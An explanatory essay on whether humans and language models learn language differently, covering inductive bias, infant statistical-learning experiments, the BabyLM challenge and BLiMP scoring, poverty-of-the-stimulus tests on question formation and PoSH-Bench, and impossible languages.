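# How humans and language models learn differently, and whether they find different patterns

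## What the claim says and how each kind of learner learns

A language model is a computer program that estimates what comes after any given stretch of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called weights, until its estimates fit a very large body of text. Children need only a small fraction as many words to learn language, and they hear them while they look around, move, handle things and deal with other people. Many linguists and psychologists think these differences lead people and models to find different patterns. A pattern is any relation in the data that helps a learner predict or classify new items.

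That statement combines three claims. The first is that people and models learn from different input and through different mechanisms. The second is that they have different inductive biases, an inductive bias being whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data. The third is that they end up relying on different regularities.

Each can be true without the others. Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, points out that one program can compute the Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it) by looping and another by repeatedly calling itself, and both give the same answers. So evidence that two learners differ in process does not show that they differ in outcome. Two learners with the same bias may still rely on different regularities because they learned from different data, and learners with different biases may come to agree if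 the data rule out every alternative.

### The argument over string statistics

Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) made all three claims in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times essay. They wrote that a child develops a grammar from very little speech because an innate "operating system" limits the languages it can learn, whereas programs like ChatGPT search huge amounts of data for patterns. They also predicted, but did not test, an error that such a program might make. "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that nobody can reason with John, but a program working by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something, might take it to mean that John will not talk to anyone.

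In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) argue mainly from differences in process. They compare language models to Andrei Markov's 1913 analysis of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, since both assign probabilities to strings of symbols. Human language, on their account, comes from a recursive function, which applies to its own results and so builds phrases inside phrases. They argue that children can build such structures without any relevant input, and at some ages use constructions that the adults around them do not. Like Bowers and Mitchell (2025) in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, they also hold that models often learn humanly "impossible" languages as well as real ones, a finding that other researchers dispute.

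Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, accepts that models and people process language in different ways but draws a milder conclusion from this difference. He argues that models recognise sentence structures well beyond those in their training data, sometimes better than people do, and so rejects the view that they are "stochastic parrots" that merely reproduce that data. In his account, a model recognises these structures by keeping a long stretch of context available at once, while people, who have much less memory, filter and suppress information.

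In the main reply, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reconstruct an argument they find behind many sceptical papers and call it the "String Statistics Strawman". According to this argument, language is a system that generates sentences from structured parts, while language models are statistical models of strings. The argument then holds that Chomsky established in 1957 that string statistics cannot characterise such a system, and concludes that language models do not model language. Chomsky's evidence was the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical although hardly anyone would ever have written it. A simple Markov model, which predicts each word from the one or few words before it, cannot tell a merely rare sentence from an ungrammatical one.

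Futrell and Mahowald argue that the conclusion doesn't follow. Children learn language from sound waves, but nobody concludes that children can represent only acoustic patterns. A system can also be both probabilistic and hierarchical. For example, a probabilistic context-free grammar is a set of rules for building phrases inside phrases, with a probability attached to each rule. It assigns probabilities to strings using hierarchical structure.

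This seems logically right, and it means that we can't conclude that a model represents only strings just because it learns from strings. But it shows only that such a model could represent more. What a particular model represents is an empirical question, as Futrell and Mahowald say, and they grant that models sometimes parse sentences wrongly and do not always generalise as people do.

### How a language model learns

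The first and largest stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and uses its weights, in a long series of multiplications and additions, to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the text reads "The cat sat on the mat" and the model has received the first five words. It might give "floor" a probability of 1/4 and "mat" 1/8, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. Since the actual next token is "mat", the training program turns the probability of "mat" into a loss, a number that grows as that probability falls. It then calculates how a tiny change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. After the update, "mat" is a little more probable in that context. The cycle repeats over trillions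 of tokens, many at a time.

Nobody labels the subjects, verbs or facts in the text, so if a model learns to represent them, it does so because representing them improved its predictions.

The usual loss is the surprisal of the correct token, the negative logarithm of its probability:

surprisal = −log₂ P(token | preceding tokens)

"Mat" has a probability of 1/8, so its surprisal is 3 bits, because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2. A token with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits, and a near-certain token has almost none. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal over a whole text, which converts that average back into a number of choices. If every token in a text had a probability of 1/8, the average would be 3 bits and the perplexity would be 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely options at each step. A text in which half the tokens have 1 bit and half have 5 also has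 a perplexity of 8.

A text's perplexity depends on the model used to measure it, which matters when researchers use perplexity to compare writers. In an experiment that Lappin reports, Ilinykh and colleagues had people and models write stories for the same sequences of film images. Measured with one model, Qwen3-VL, the human stories had a perplexity of 13.58 and the models' stories had perplexities between 3.12 and 4.31. Lappin concludes that human narrative is less predictable, but these figures show only that it is less predictable to a language model. Models that learned from similar text may well predict one another's prose easily.

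Fine-tuning continues the same weight updates on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The model can learn a narrower pattern from these examples than its designers intended. Lappin describes work in which researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models fine-tuned this way generally do as well as people on new sentence pairs from the same collection, but BERT's accuracy fell markedly on pairs from other sources.

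In-context learning does not change a model's weights. If a user defines three invented words in the prompt, the model can use them in a sentence while the definitions remain in its context, but it cannot draw on those definitions in a new conversation that doesn't include them. In people, temporary use and lasting learning are less separate, because taking in an instruction generally leaves some trace in memory.

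Current systems also learn from more than text prediction. Many take in images, and developers commonly apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that human raters or an automatic check score highly. Futrell and Mahowald expect such training to supply some of the interaction and communicative purpose that pretraining lacks.

### How people learn

People learn language from much less data than large models do. Wilcox and Newport (2026), in *A promise of LLMs*, put a person's linguistic input at roughly 100 million words, compared with 30 trillion for large models. People also have to process speech quickly. Infants hear three or four syllables a second, according to Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, and have little working memory to hold them. Parents seldom correct a child's grammar, though their responses to babbling do shape the sounds an infant makes. Children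 learn much of the rest from exposure alone. By twelve months, they have acquired the sound categories of their native language just by listening.

People also start learning language with knowledge that a newly initialised model lacks. Tenenbaum (2026) argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* that intelligence begins with mental models of the world, which an animal or a baby uses to predict the effects of its actions and choose among them. Language comes later and attaches to these models. He contrasts this "growing up" with the "scaling up" of AI companies, which start from simple pattern prediction and hope that the rest will emerge. Tenenbaum has spent his career building Bayesian models of cognition, in which a mind combines prior knowledge with new evidence, so he is arguing for his own programme. Still, it is hard to deny that infants and animals learn a good deal without language.

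People still learn from statistics. The classic evidence is an experiment by Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*. Fluent speech has no reliable pauses between words, so infants must find the word boundaries another way. The researchers made up four three-syllable words and had a speech synthesiser recite them in random order for two minutes, in a monotone, without pauses or stress (*bidakupadotigolabubidaku...*). The only clue to the word boundaries was the transitional probability between syllables, which is how often syllable Y follows syllable X divided by how often X occurs. It was 1.0 within a word, where *da* always followed *bi*, for example, and 0.33 across a boundary.

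Twenty-four infants then heard single items repeatedly, and the researchers timed how long each infant looked towards a blinking light while the sound played. The infants looked for an average of 7.97 seconds during the made-up words and 8.85 seconds during the same syllables in a new order. A second group of 24 had a harder test, which compared the words with "part-words" that the infants had also heard in the stream. Each part-word joined the last syllable of one word to the first two of another. This group looked for an average of 6.77 seconds during the words and 7.60 seconds during the part-words. Both differences are under a second but statistically reliable, which implies that the infants could tell the words from the other items.

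Part-words were also rarer in the stream than words, so an infant could have passed the second test by tracking frequency alone. A follow-up, *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants*, identified transitional probability as the statistic infants used, although Aslin and Saffran add that learners can also use frequency.

Like language models in pretraining, infants learn conditional probabilities from a sequence alone, with no reward or teacher. The experiment shows that infants are sensitive to these probabilities, but it doesn't show how their brains learn them.

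### When the data fit more than one rule

Suppose a teacher shows a learner several red circles and calls each one a "dax", then shows several blue squares and says they are not daxes. The learner may have picked up a rule about colour or about shape, and more red circles and blue squares won't reveal which. A red square will, because a learner who went by colour will call it a dax and one who went by shape won't.

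Strictly, other rules fit the examples too, and a second test object helps to sort them out:

| Rule | Red square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red things are daxes | dax | not a dax |
| Circles are daxes | not a dax | dax |
| Only red circles are daxes | not a dax | not a dax |
| Anything red or circular is a dax | dax | dax |

Many comparisons of learners use the same logic. Researchers give people and models material that fits several rules, then test them on items where the rules give different answers. Since the training examples favour none of the rules, the learner's answers show its inductive bias. With real data, a learner must choose among far more possible rules. Aslin and Newport (2012) describe a learner who must select the correct structure from infinitely many candidates without a teacher.

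A bias can be hard or soft. A learner with a hard bias for shape could not represent the colour rule. With a soft bias, it would start with shape and switch to colour after enough red squares turned out to be daxes. Futrell and Mahowald argue that large neural networks rely almost entirely on soft biases, because they can represent an enormous range of rules but favour some over others. Older theories of grammar leaned towards hard biases, with a child setting a few innate switches. Wilcox and Newport find graded biases in animals too. A duckling will follow many kinds of moving object, but it attaches more strongly to a real duck or a sphere than to other shapes. In nature, these preferences are usually enough to attach it to its mother.

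Children's biases are strong enough to change the language they receive. When the speech around them uses a form inconsistently, children often make it regular, while adults reproduce the inconsistency, as language models often do. Wilcox and Newport think models should be tested on this.

English question formation is a well-studied case with the same structure as the dax problem. Two rules fit the change from "The cat can play" to "Can the cat play?": move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results for "The cat that has slept can play". The main-clause rule produces "Can the cat that has slept play?", while the first-auxiliary rule produces the ungrammatical "Has the cat that slept can play?" Futrell and Mahowald cite McCoy and colleagues, who in 2018 found that recurrent networks, an older design, learned a rule based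 on word order. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a different and more realistic objective, and their models learned the hierarchical rule, which moves the main clause's auxiliary. A network's bias can therefore come from its training objective rather than its architecture.

Data can have a similar effect. Lampinen argues in *Rich data drive generalization* that variety in the training material changes how a system generalises, even when that variety is unrelated to the rule in question. Similarly, according to Aslin and Saffran, infants generalise broadly after many different examples of a pattern and cautiously after few. A learner's existing knowledge also narrows the patterns it will consider next. So when a person and a model classify the red square differently, the bias behind each answer may come from earlier experience rather than being innate in the person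 or built into the model.

### Behaviour and mechanism

Behavioural tests compare the accuracy, errors and ratings of people and models on the same items. The result can depend heavily on how the tester asks. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, notes that a model that has only been pretrained seems unable to judge whether a sentence is grammatical when asked directly, although measuring its surprisal shows that it distinguishes good sentences from bad ones. Young children also use language long before they can make such judgements.

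Lappin recounts a dispute about the same point. Lakretz and colleagues tested several models on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", where "holds" must agree with "man". Accuracy was nearly perfect without "near the cabinet" and fell below chance with it. Lampinen objected that people in such experiments receive instructions, while the models had received none. He put two example sentences into the prompt, and the smaller of his two models did at least as well as people. He also used different models from Lakretz's, so the prompt may not explain all of the improvement.

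Close agreement in scores can also hide a difference. Jang and colleagues, again in Lappin's account, asked people and models to rate how natural sentences sounded. Without a picture, the ratings of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, correlated with human ratings at 0.84. When an image came before the sentence, the model's ratings moved toward the middle of the scale, but people's hardly did. People's ratings do move toward the middle when the sentence follows a text. Lappin argues that people disregard the picture and the model cannot. This is plausible, but ratings alone do not show how people or the model processed the picture.

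Interpretability research looks inside the model. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular, from the model's internal activity. If it succeeds, the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use a causal intervention, in which they alter that activity, for instance from singular to plural, and check whether the output changes from "holds" to "hold". Futrell and Mahowald base their case for hierarchical structure in models largely on such experiments. They also warn that an overly flexible interpretability method can find structure that is not in the model.

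Even if a human and a model behaved identically, that would not show that they work the same way. The vision scientist David Marr drew the standard distinction in 1982, between three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers its representations and steps, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry them out. The two Fibonacci programs are alike at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. Nair and Phillips (2026), in *Across the Levels of Analysis*, apply the distinction to sentence processing. They argue that a model's estimate of a word's probability does not by itself explain the mental computations a person uses to predict that word.

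Resnik doubts that language models qualify as models of human language at any of Marr's levels of analysis. He notes that medical researchers study influenza in ferrets because they already know that ferrets share relevant lung physiology with people, whereas we have no comparable knowledge to justify using language models to study human language. He imagines aliens who read nearly everything ever written and become superb conversationalists, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours.

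The usual answer is convergence, the idea that a hard enough problem has few solutions, so different systems that solve it tend to develop similar mechanisms. Resnik replies that language is several distinct problems, and that similar problems can have different solutions, since sharks hunt by sensing electric fields while dolphins hunt similar prey by echolocation. Wilcox and Newport think the gap in data means that models and children face different problems. Futrell and Mahowald answer that people process sound, syntax and meaning in a more unified way than Resnik allows. They add that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from a shark whose brain they could probe.

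Only evidence from inside both learners can settle how far humans and models converge, and researchers can examine models much more directly than people. Researchers with access to a model's weights can read and overwrite any number in it. With people, they depend mostly on recordings from outside the skull. Aslin and Saffran say these recordings make it very hard to assign a causal role to any one part of the mature brain.

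## Learning grammar from a child's amount of language

Children learn most of their language's grammar by about age five. Large language models also write grammatical sentences, but only after training on far more words than anyone hears in a lifetime. Researchers have therefore trained small models on roughly the amount of language a child hears, to see how much grammar the models learn and whether they learn the same rules as children.

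### The size of the gap

Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, start from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including speech they overhear. Over twelve years that makes 24 to 84 million words, which they round up to 100 million. BabyLM, the group behind the research competition described below, sets the child's figure against Chinchilla, a language model that saw 1.4 trillion words in training. The division is simple:

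1,400,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 14,000

Chinchilla was therefore trained on about 14,000 words for every word a twelve-year-old has heard. For the 30 trillion words that Wilcox and Newport give for large models, the ratio is 300,000 to one. The gap is wider for grammar, because the relevant age is closer to five. By then a child has heard an estimated 6 to 60 million words.

These ratios leave a lot out. A child hears rhythm and intonation, sees some of what people are talking about, and gets replies. But a child also has to find the words in a stream of sound, while a model receives them already separated. The count also starts at birth, so it omits whatever evolution contributed to the brain.

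The division above also counts each word only once, although people replay experiences in memory and developers of small models usually train on the same text several times. After ten passes over 100 million words, a model has processed a billion words, but the division would still count only 100 million.

### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM has run a yearly competition since 2023 to train the best language model on a limited number of words. The main track, Strict, allows 100 million words, and Strict-Small allows 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years.

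The first two competitions set no limit on the number of passes over the data (epochs), but since 2025 the limit has been about ten. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) explain that the 2024 competition rewarded entrants who used more computing power. They accept that a child may keep learning from remembered speech after first hearing it, but find hundreds of repetitions of every sentence implausible.

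The organisers supply a corpus, which entrants may replace in whole or in part. The 2026 version contains 28.4 million words from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations with children, and 25.5 million from children's stories. Film subtitles add 21.8 million words and Simple English Wikipedia adds 15.3 million. Most of the rest is recorded conversation between adults. The corpus only loosely approximates what a child hears, because nobody has 100 million words of transcribed speech to children, and part of CHILDES is the children's own speech.

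### How a minimal pair is scored

The competition's main test of grammar is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. A minimal pair is an acceptable sentence and an unacceptable one that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering twelve areas of grammar.

The test program feeds the model both sentences in a pair and adds up the surprisal of each sentence's tokens, without asking the model any questions about grammar. Suppose that after "Mary" a model gives "likes" a probability of 1/16 and "like" 1/128, which are surprisals of 4 and 7 bits. If the other words add up to 12 bits in each sentence, the totals are 16 and 19 bits. The model gets this pair right because the acceptable sentence has the lower total. The BLiMP score is the proportion of pairs the model gets right, and guessing would give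 0.5.

The two sentences share nearly all their words, so differences in topic and vocabulary mostly cancel out. The score depends only on which sentence the model gives the higher probability, so a model that separates them by a hundredth of a bit in the right direction scores the same as one that gives the wrong sentence a far lower probability.

The human baseline comes from 20 paid judges, who each saw five pairs from every set, or 335 in all. Individual judges matched BLiMP's answers a little under 90% of the time, and their pooled judgements matched 96% of the time. Some linguists think the comparison makes models look too good, since people can judge a sentence without seeing a near-identical alternative beside it.

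### What the small models score

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares BabyLM winners with the competition's baselines and with models from related studies. It reports that GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, scored highest on BLiMP, with 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million. The appendix gives 0.71 for the 10-million-word version, but it also lists an earlier winner, ELC-BERT, at 0.80 with the same amount of training data, so the best score for 10 million words is about 0.8 either way.

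Much of the learning happens early. In one family of models that learned from Wikipedia and books, the score rose 14 points, from 0.59 to 0.73, when the training text grew from 1 million to 10 million words, but only 7 more points, to 0.80, when it grew to 100 million.

A score of 0.86 is close to that of an individual human judge, but the training behind it was not very childlike. GPT-BERT learns partly by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas a listener has only the words heard so far. GPT-2, an older design that predicts only from left to right, scored 0.66 and 0.75 with the same two limits on training words. Two thirds of the winning GPT-BERT's training text also came from collections of educational web pages and machine-written text outside BabyLM's corpus. Only about a tenth of its training data was speech to children.

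Results from the 2026 competition are still partial. Its workshop is in Budapest in late October, and the scores so far come from the public leaderboard and the entrants' own papers. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), which describes a French entry, gives 80.75% as the best English BLiMP score on the leaderboard at the time of writing. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) reports 78.22% for models that learn how to divide words into tokens, compared with 74.73% for GPT-2. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 72.34% on the 10-million-word track, which placed eighth among 127 entries.

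None of these beats Bazin and colleagues' 0.86, but the scores are not strictly comparable. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reports 74.56% to 79.29% for the organisers' GPT-BERT models on the 100-million-word track when the test program scores them from left to right.

An entry in the competition's new multilingual track can keep to the word limit and still benefit from far more data. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) led the track at the time of submission, with an average score across English, Dutch and Chinese tasks about 11 points above the baseline. Roughly 9 of those points came from preparing the text, which included having an existing language model shorten and translate it. That model had already learned from vastly more language than any child hears. The method is useful engineering, but it provides little evidence about what a child's input alone can teach.

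### The poverty of the stimulus

BLiMP mostly tests constructions that are common in any large sample of English. The long-running dispute about children concerns rarer ones. Noam Chomsky's poverty-of-the-stimulus argument holds that children know things about grammar which their input could not have taught them. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set it out in steps:

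1. A child has to find the correct rule among many possible ones.
2. What the child hears is limited, noisy and compatible with several of these rules.
3. Children reliably arrive at the correct rule anyway.
4. It is not obvious how a general-purpose learner could do that from the same input.
5. So children must have biases specific to language that guide them to it.

The second step depends on what kinds of evidence children get. Parents rarely tell a child that a sentence is ungrammatical, and for some rules, the sentences that would show which rule is correct hardly ever occur. Opponents reply that children can use indirect evidence, which comes from other kinds of sentences that suggest the same structure.

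Language models can help test the fourth step because a standard neural network has no grammar built in. If one learned the correct rule from a child's input, language-specific biases would not be necessary. If it failed, the argument could still be right but would not be proved, since another general-purpose learner might succeed.

### Two rules for asking a question

The usual test case is the choice, introduced earlier, between two rules for forming English yes/no questions. The rules agree on nearly everything a child hears:

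| Statement | Move the first auxiliary | Move the main clause's auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The boy can read. | Can the boy read? | Can the boy read? |
| The boy who has talked can read. | Has the boy who talked can read? | Can the boy who has talked read? |

They give different results only for the second statement, whose subject contains a relative clause, "who has talked". To move "can", a learner has to treat "the boy who has talked" as a single unit. A learner that goes only by the order of the words will move "has" instead.

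Questions that distinguish the rules make up less than 0.1% of sentences in speech to children by one estimate, and 0.22% in the more varied corpus that Yang and colleagues assembled. Yet experiments since the 1980s have found that children between three and five overwhelmingly follow the hierarchical rule. They make plenty of mistakes, but they typically repeat the right auxiliary, as in "Can the boy who has talked can read?", rather than moving the wrong one.

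In *How poor is the stimulus?*, Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023) trained models on speech to children and tested them on this contrast. They took the North American English part of CHILDES and removed the children's own utterances, which left 9.6 million words. They trained two kinds of network to predict the next word. One was a transformer, the design behind current chatbots, which can refer back to any earlier word directly. The other was an LSTM, an older design that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Neither has a built-in preference for hierarchical structure.

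The models learned the statistics of the corpus well. On held-out text, the transformers had an average perplexity of 19.69 and the LSTMs 20.05, compared with 24.37 for a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four. The transformers and LSTMs also did well on many ordinary minimal pairs.

For the question test, the researchers started from statements such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try". They made six questions from each one by putting either auxiliary at the front and deleting the first auxiliary, the main one or neither from the original statement. They recorded which of the six each model gave the highest probability. The correct question, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", was the second least common choice. The most common was "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which puts the first auxiliary at the front but deletes the main one.

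Two of the six questions depend only on hierarchical structure: the correct one and the one that repeats the main auxiliary. Together they accounted for 26% of the LSTMs' choices and 27% of the transformers', compared with the 33% expected from picking at random.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models to turn statements into questions, using 10,870 pairs from real speech to children. On new examples of the same kind, both the LSTMs and the transformers chose the right first word almost every time. On sentences where the two rules produce different questions, they followed the first-auxiliary rule more often than the hierarchical one. Training them first to predict words across the whole corpus made the LSTMs slightly more likely to follow the hierarchical rule and the transformers less likely.

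"Linear rule" only roughly describes what these networks learned. With some pairs of auxiliaries, a model usually began the question with the same word, whether that word was the first auxiliary or the main one. Linguists debating the two rules have rarely considered this kind of dependence on particular words.

The experiment is good evidence that these networks do not learn the child's rule from transcripts of child-directed speech. It is weaker evidence for an innate grammar, although Yedetore and colleagues lean towards that view. The training set was near the bottom of the 10 to 33 million words they estimate for a three-year-old, and it lacked intonation, meaning, visual information and conversation.

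### Does the training objective explain the failure?

Ahuja and colleagues found that a more realistic training objective led networks to the hierarchical rule. This may not fully answer Yedetore's finding, but it does mean that when one network fails, neural networks in general, or even others with the same architecture, won't necessarily fail too.

But the models in Yedetore's first experiment also learned by predicting the next word, and they failed. The difference in results is most likely due to the data. Bazin and colleagues point out that Ahuja's models did not learn from child-oriented text, and Yang and colleagues note that most positive results on question formation come from synthetic sentences. A small artificial language can provide clear, repeated cues to hierarchy that are rare or hard to detect in real speech. The objective changes which rule a network learns from a given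 body of text, but nobody has shown that the right objective is enough for a network to learn the hierarchical rule from the language a child hears.

### Four rare constructions, from 10 to 100 million words

Yang and colleagues extended the test to more data and more constructions. Their benchmark, PoSH-Bench, has 4,500 minimal pairs covering yes/no questions and three other phenomena that linguists cite in poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments. The first is island constraints, which forbid forming a question about a word in certain positions, such as inside an "after" clause. The second is binding rules, which determine whom "herself" can refer to. The third is when "want to" can shrink to "wanna".

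They trained GPT-2-style transformers on a mixture of transcribed speech and simple writing. Speech made up about three quarters of the corpora of up to 50 million words, but only 38% of the 100-million-word one. They removed every sentence that directly demonstrated the rules for questions and binding from the smaller corpora, but did not filter the 100-million-word one. For comparison, the last column gives scores for the original GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of text. Scores are percentages, and guessing would give 50.

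| Construction | Acceptable / unacceptable | 10M words | 50M | 100M | Original GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? / Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 68.2 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Questions | Will the man who did read the book leave? / Did the man who read the book will leave? | 55.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Binding | The boy said the girl likes herself / The boy said the girl likes himself | 52.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
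| Wanna | When do you wanna laugh? / Who do you wanna laugh? | 77.7 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

Average accuracy at 10 million words is about 64% (Bazin and colleagues give it as 0.65). This is well below the same design's score at 100 million words on BLiMP, which tests more ordinary grammar. More data improves accuracy on islands, binding and "wanna", but not on questions, where models trained on 100 million words are no longer reliably better than chance.

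Large models can learn the contrast. The original GPT-2 reaches 78.7% on questions, and GPT-5.4, a recent OpenAI model, scores above 90% on every part of the benchmark. GPT-2 scores low on "wanna", probably because it was trained on written text, where the word rarely appears.

Yang and colleagues conclude from the above-chance scores at 10 million words that transformers can learn hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence alone. Their own baseline is a reason for some caution. A 5-gram model, which has no representation of hierarchy, was trained on the same 10 million words and scored 60.7% on questions, better than the transformer, and 77.4% on "wanna", practically the same as the transformer. So a model can get those scores from short runs of words. The evidence is much stronger for islands, where the 5-gram model scored only 58.3%, and for binding at 50 million words, where it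 scored below chance while the transformer scored 65.1%.

Putting the sentences that give direct evidence back at their natural rate made no consistent difference. The average for transformers at 50 million words was slightly lower with those sentences than without them. This counts against one simple explanation of the gap, that models see too few of the rare, decisive sentences they need. It also means that whatever the models learned about islands and binding must have come largely from other sentences.

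These curves should be compared with children's results cautiously, because the child studies used different tasks, such as acting out sentences or answering questions about stories. Still, children show sensitivity to some islands at three and master binding between about three and six. By then they have heard at most a few tens of millions of words, while the models scored only 73% on binding after 100 million.

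### Does speech to children teach better than an encyclopedia?

People speak to small children in short, repetitive sentences. An influential 2021 study found that English models learned grammar better from such speech than from other text when tested on vocabulary that children know. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison in English, French and German, with two training objectives and three sets of minimal pairs, and found no consistent advantage. In the English results that Bazin and colleagues cite, GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 0.61 on BLiMP whether the words came from speech to children (CHILDES) or from Wikipedia.

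The PoSH-Bench results are also mixed. At 100 million words, transformers trained on the child-style corpus scored 73.1% on binding, against 60.7% for those trained on Wikipedia. They also did much better on "wanna", which Wikipedia almost never contains. On questions, Wikipedia did better at every corpus size, with 60.4% against 51.9% at 100 million words. (These published scores contradict Yang and colleagues' statement that the child-style data won on questions too.) Wikipedia may have done better because its sentences are longer and contain more of the relative clauses that the question test requires.

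Bazin and colleagues infer that models and infants are computationally different. They reason that if a model learned as an infant does, making its input more like an infant's should affect how well it performs. This is less convincing because researchers disagree about how much child-directed speech helps children. Tsimane children in Bolivia, for example, learn their language despite hearing very little speech directed at them. It's also possible that this kind of speech helps children through attention and shared activity, which transcripts don't record.

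### What might close the gap

**Innate grammar.** Yang and colleagues think their results challenge the claim that innate syntax is the only route to these rules. Bazin and colleagues, using many of the same results, say the models have neither refuted nor confirmed the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Their position seems safer for questions, where no model trained on a child's quantity of child-style language has come close to learning the rule. The evidence that an innate rule isn't strictly necessary is stronger for islands, because scores rise steadily and a model of short word sequences can't match them. These experiments can only test whether one kind of learner manages without an innate grammar, not whether children have one.

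A separate test, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set, measures the bias itself. A model learns to sort sentences from examples that fit two rules, just as the red circles fitted two meanings of "dax". One rule is superficial, such as whether "the" comes before "a", and the other is grammatical, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". The model then sorts new sentences for which the two rules give different answers. Scores run from −1 for always following the superficial rule to 1 for always following the grammatical one. ELC-BERT scored −0.01 after training on 10 million words and 0.10 after 100 million, and most entries to the first BabyLM competition had negative scores. Models trained on a child's amount of language can therefore score 0.8 on BLiMP and still have almost no preference for grammatical rules over superficial ones.

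**Built-in priors.** A middle position is that children need a head start more general than a grammar. In Bayesian terms this is a prior, the expectations a learner holds before seeing the data. Researchers can give a neural network something similar by changing its early training or its internal workings. Yang and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with a small GPT-2 trained on 10 million words.

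The mildest method first trained the network on an artificial language of brackets, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. This gives the network practice tracking unfinished structures before it is trained on any English. The strongest method used a parser, a program that works out the grammatical tree of a sentence, and pushed the network to attend to words according to their distance in that tree.

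The remaining method imitated a child's limited working memory. A transformer computes an attention score for each earlier word, which controls how much it draws on that word. The researchers subtracted a penalty from this score:

penalty = 0.6ᵗ × distance

Here *t* is the number of the current pass through the data and distance is how many positions back the word is. For a word ten positions back, the penalty is 6 when *t* is 1 and about 0.06 when *t* is 10. The network therefore concentrates on nearby words at first and gradually gains access to the whole context. The idea comes from the linguist Elissa Newport, who proposed in 1990 that children learn grammar well partly because they can't hold much in mind.

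These biases improved general grammatical ability, but each helped with only some of the PoSH-Bench constructions. This is evidence against the idea that any bias towards hierarchy will make a model generalise as children do. Other biases, or the same ones with more data, might still do so. A defender of innate grammar could also fairly say that training on brackets is very different from having the specific principles linguists propose.

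**Order of learning.** Children hear simpler sentences first, and many BabyLM entrants have copied this by sorting the training text from simple to complex, based on sentence length, vocabulary or grammar. Sorting by these measures has not helped consistently. Methods that choose the next examples based on the model's own progress have done better, although nobody has evidence that children's input is arranged that way.

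The BabyLM competition ran separate tracks for models trained on both pictures and text and for models that interacted with another model during training. Choshen and colleagues report that no picture-trained entry beat the organisers' baselines and no interactive entry beat the best text-only ones. The organisers closed both tracks in 2026, partly because there were few entries, and now allow these methods in the main competition.

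The result for vision agrees with what is known about children. Blind children learn language, so vision can't be necessary for grammar, though it may help with learning what words refer to. The result for social learning is much less informative, because the interactive entries learned from another program's text or from numerical scores. A toddler chooses what to ask about, gets an answer from someone who can see what she is pointing at, and can tell from the reply whether she was understood. No BabyLM entry has trained a model under conditions like these, so the competition's results can't show how much they contribute to a child's grammar.

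## Languages no human speaks: what models find easy and hard

Researchers can also test a learner's inductive bias on languages that nobody speaks. Linguists call a language impossible if a child could not acquire it as a native language. A standard example is a grammar that counts words, such as one that negates a sentence by adding a particle after the third word, whatever that word is. No known language does this, and many linguists think this is because children are biased towards rules about phrases. A model that learned a counting grammar as easily as English would seem to lack that bias.

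Chomsky and colleagues claimed in their essay that programs like ChatGPT learn languages that humans can learn and languages that humans can't equally well. As Quanta Magazine (2025) remarks, this criticism sounds contradictory at first, because it faults the models for learning too well. They reason that the limits of the human mind explain both why languages resemble one another and why children learn them so fast, so a learner without those limits would explain neither.

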